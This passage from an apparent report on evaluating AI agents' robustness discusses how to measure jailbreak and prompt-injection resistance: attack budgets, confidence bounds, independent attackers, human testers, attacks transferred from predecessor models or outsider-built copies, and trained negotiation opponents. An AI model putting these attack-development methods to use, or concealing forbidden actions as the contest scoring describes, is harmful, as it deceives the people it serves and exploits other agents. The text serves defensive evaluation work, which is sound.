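The number of attempts is only one of an attacker's resources. For jailbreaks, which try to get a model to give help it should refuse, OpenAI plots how often the model withstands every attack as the number of attempts grows. A fuller test would make similar plots for the computing power used to train the attacker and the number of practice encounters. These plots would show whether a developer had made an agent harder to exploit, even if it was not completely secure. This is the idea behind the training-compute robustness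 that Tseng and colleagues defined for Go.

The plot may not level off. In the public contest, successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout, so there was no sign that people were running out of ideas. Jain and colleagues' contests also ended before the success rate levelled off.

A perfect score needs careful reading as well. Suppose an agent plays 50 independent games against an adversary and loses none. The highest true loss rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

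$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 5.8\%$$

The one-sided 95% upper bound is therefore about 6%. For larger samples, a quick approximation is three divided by the number of games.

The browsing test shows why independence matters. With safeguards, none of the attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.3%. But the ten attempts in a scenario are similar, so counting each scenario once gives a bound of about 2.7% on the share of similar scenarios in which ten attempts would succeed. Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test, and a better attacker could exceed them.

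### Other attackers, including people

An attacker may fail because of its own blind spots, even if the agent is exploitable. In the nine-round Go experiment, two newly trained adversaries rarely won at a level of search where another adversary won most of its games. Jain and colleagues' three language-model attackers together found more successful inputs than the best one did alone, though they also made more attempts.

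The test attackers' independence from those used in training matters more than their number. If a developer trains and tests a defence against the same attacker, the result will look too good. OpenAI partly avoided this with Astra by taking half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker that had produced no training data. OpenAI says the attackers in its longer conversations also differed greatly from those used in training.

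Human testers remain useful even though GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 far more successfully than people did. Jain and colleagues note that a language model may refuse to try certain attacks that a person might try. Testers' skill also matters, since a few participants had a disproportionate influence on the public contest's results. Recruiting a few experts may therefore add more than recruiting a larger number of testers.

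People can also help by repeating an attack that a machine has found, as Kellin Pelrine did with the cyclic attack in Go. For a shopping agent, a developer could describe a trained seller's strategy to human negotiators and see whether they get similar prices. If they do, the weakness will be easy to exploit once the strategy becomes known.

### Older versions and copies

An attacker may already have practised against a model's predecessor. Anthropic's browsing test covers this case, since the attacks came from Claude Opus 4.7. Without safeguards, 29 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, 20 of them after Opus 4.8 had taken over. Opus 4.8 handled about 11% of the attempts, so roughly one in six of those succeeded, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of those Fable 5.1 handled itself.

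The attacks may have worked better on Opus 4.8 because it is closely related to Opus 4.7, or because the flagged scenarios were easier to attack. Either way, an old model kept as a backup can still have weaknesses that its replacement lacks. OpenAI also checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer work on Astra.

Neither company reports attacks developed on a copy of its agent. A developer could build a copy using only the access an outsider has, train an attacker against it, then try the attack on the real agent. Repeating this with copies built from 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of the agent's answers would show how well query limits protect it. It would also provide the missing evidence about how closely a copy must match a frontier agent for attacks developed on the copy to work on the real one.

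### Contests without injected text

An agent that ignored every planted instruction could still lose money in negotiations. The bargaining studies suggest a test in which the developer sets a private limit for each side, keeps the agent fixed and trains an opponent to obtain as much of the available gain as it can. The score is how far the agent's share of the gain falls below its share against ordinary opponents.

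The developer should then look for a cycle by having the trained opponent and some ordinary negotiators negotiate with other agents. If a trained seller gets better prices than ordinary sellers from one shopping agent, but worse prices than they do from a different buyer, the first agent probably has a specific weakness. If the trained seller does better against everyone, it may simply be a good negotiator, or all the agents may share the weakness, in which case switching models would not help.

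### Objections

No testing budget is large enough to rule out a successful attack, because a more persistent attacker might succeed where the last one failed. But a developer can still report what an attacker with a stated budget achieved, which helps customers whose likely opponents have smaller budgets. The report becomes misleading only if the developer omits the budget or presents the result as proof of safety.

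Publishing the results could help attackers choose a target, especially if the scores show which tasks each model handles worst. Publishing working attacks would help them even more, since some strategies from the public contest worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several model families.

As a compromise, Dziemian and colleagues published the test software and 95 attacks on the open Qwen model, none of which had worked on a closed model. Each company received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, while the British and American institutes received the full set. Outsiders can use the software to test models with their own attacks, but they have to ask the organisers for results on the full collection. Customers mostly need the test design, the budget and the success rates, which a developer can publish without the attack texts.

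Testing also has to keep up with frequent releases, such as Anthropic's four models in about ten weeks. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) appeared on 22 September, three weeks after the Fable 5.1 card. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered the launch of Haiku 5.5 on 8 October, and by 11 November Mowshowitz was reviewing the next system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

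Some attackers, such as Slingshot, are quick to train, although those in the nine-round Go experiment took far longer. A developer could run its existing attackers before release, train a new one afterwards and publish the result as an update. OpenAI already revises its system cards after release, and updated the Astra card on three dates in September. But customers would be using the agent before the hardest test was complete. If the agent can spend large sums, it might be better to delay its release or limit its powers until that test is done.

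The lack of an agreed score is harder to resolve. In the public contest, software checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and a language model usually rated whether the final answer concealed it. The organisers based the pass mark on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. These choices affect the success rate, but readers can see them.

Tasks such as negotiating a salary or planning a holiday may have no single correct outcome. A test can use simplified versions in which each side's preferences are known, as the bargaining studies do, but an agent may behave differently when a real user has vague or changing wishes. Testers could also compare the agent with a competent person in the same position, similar to the human-robustness standard for Go programs. This would avoid the need for a perfect answer, but it would be slow and expensive, and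 the person might fall for the same trick.
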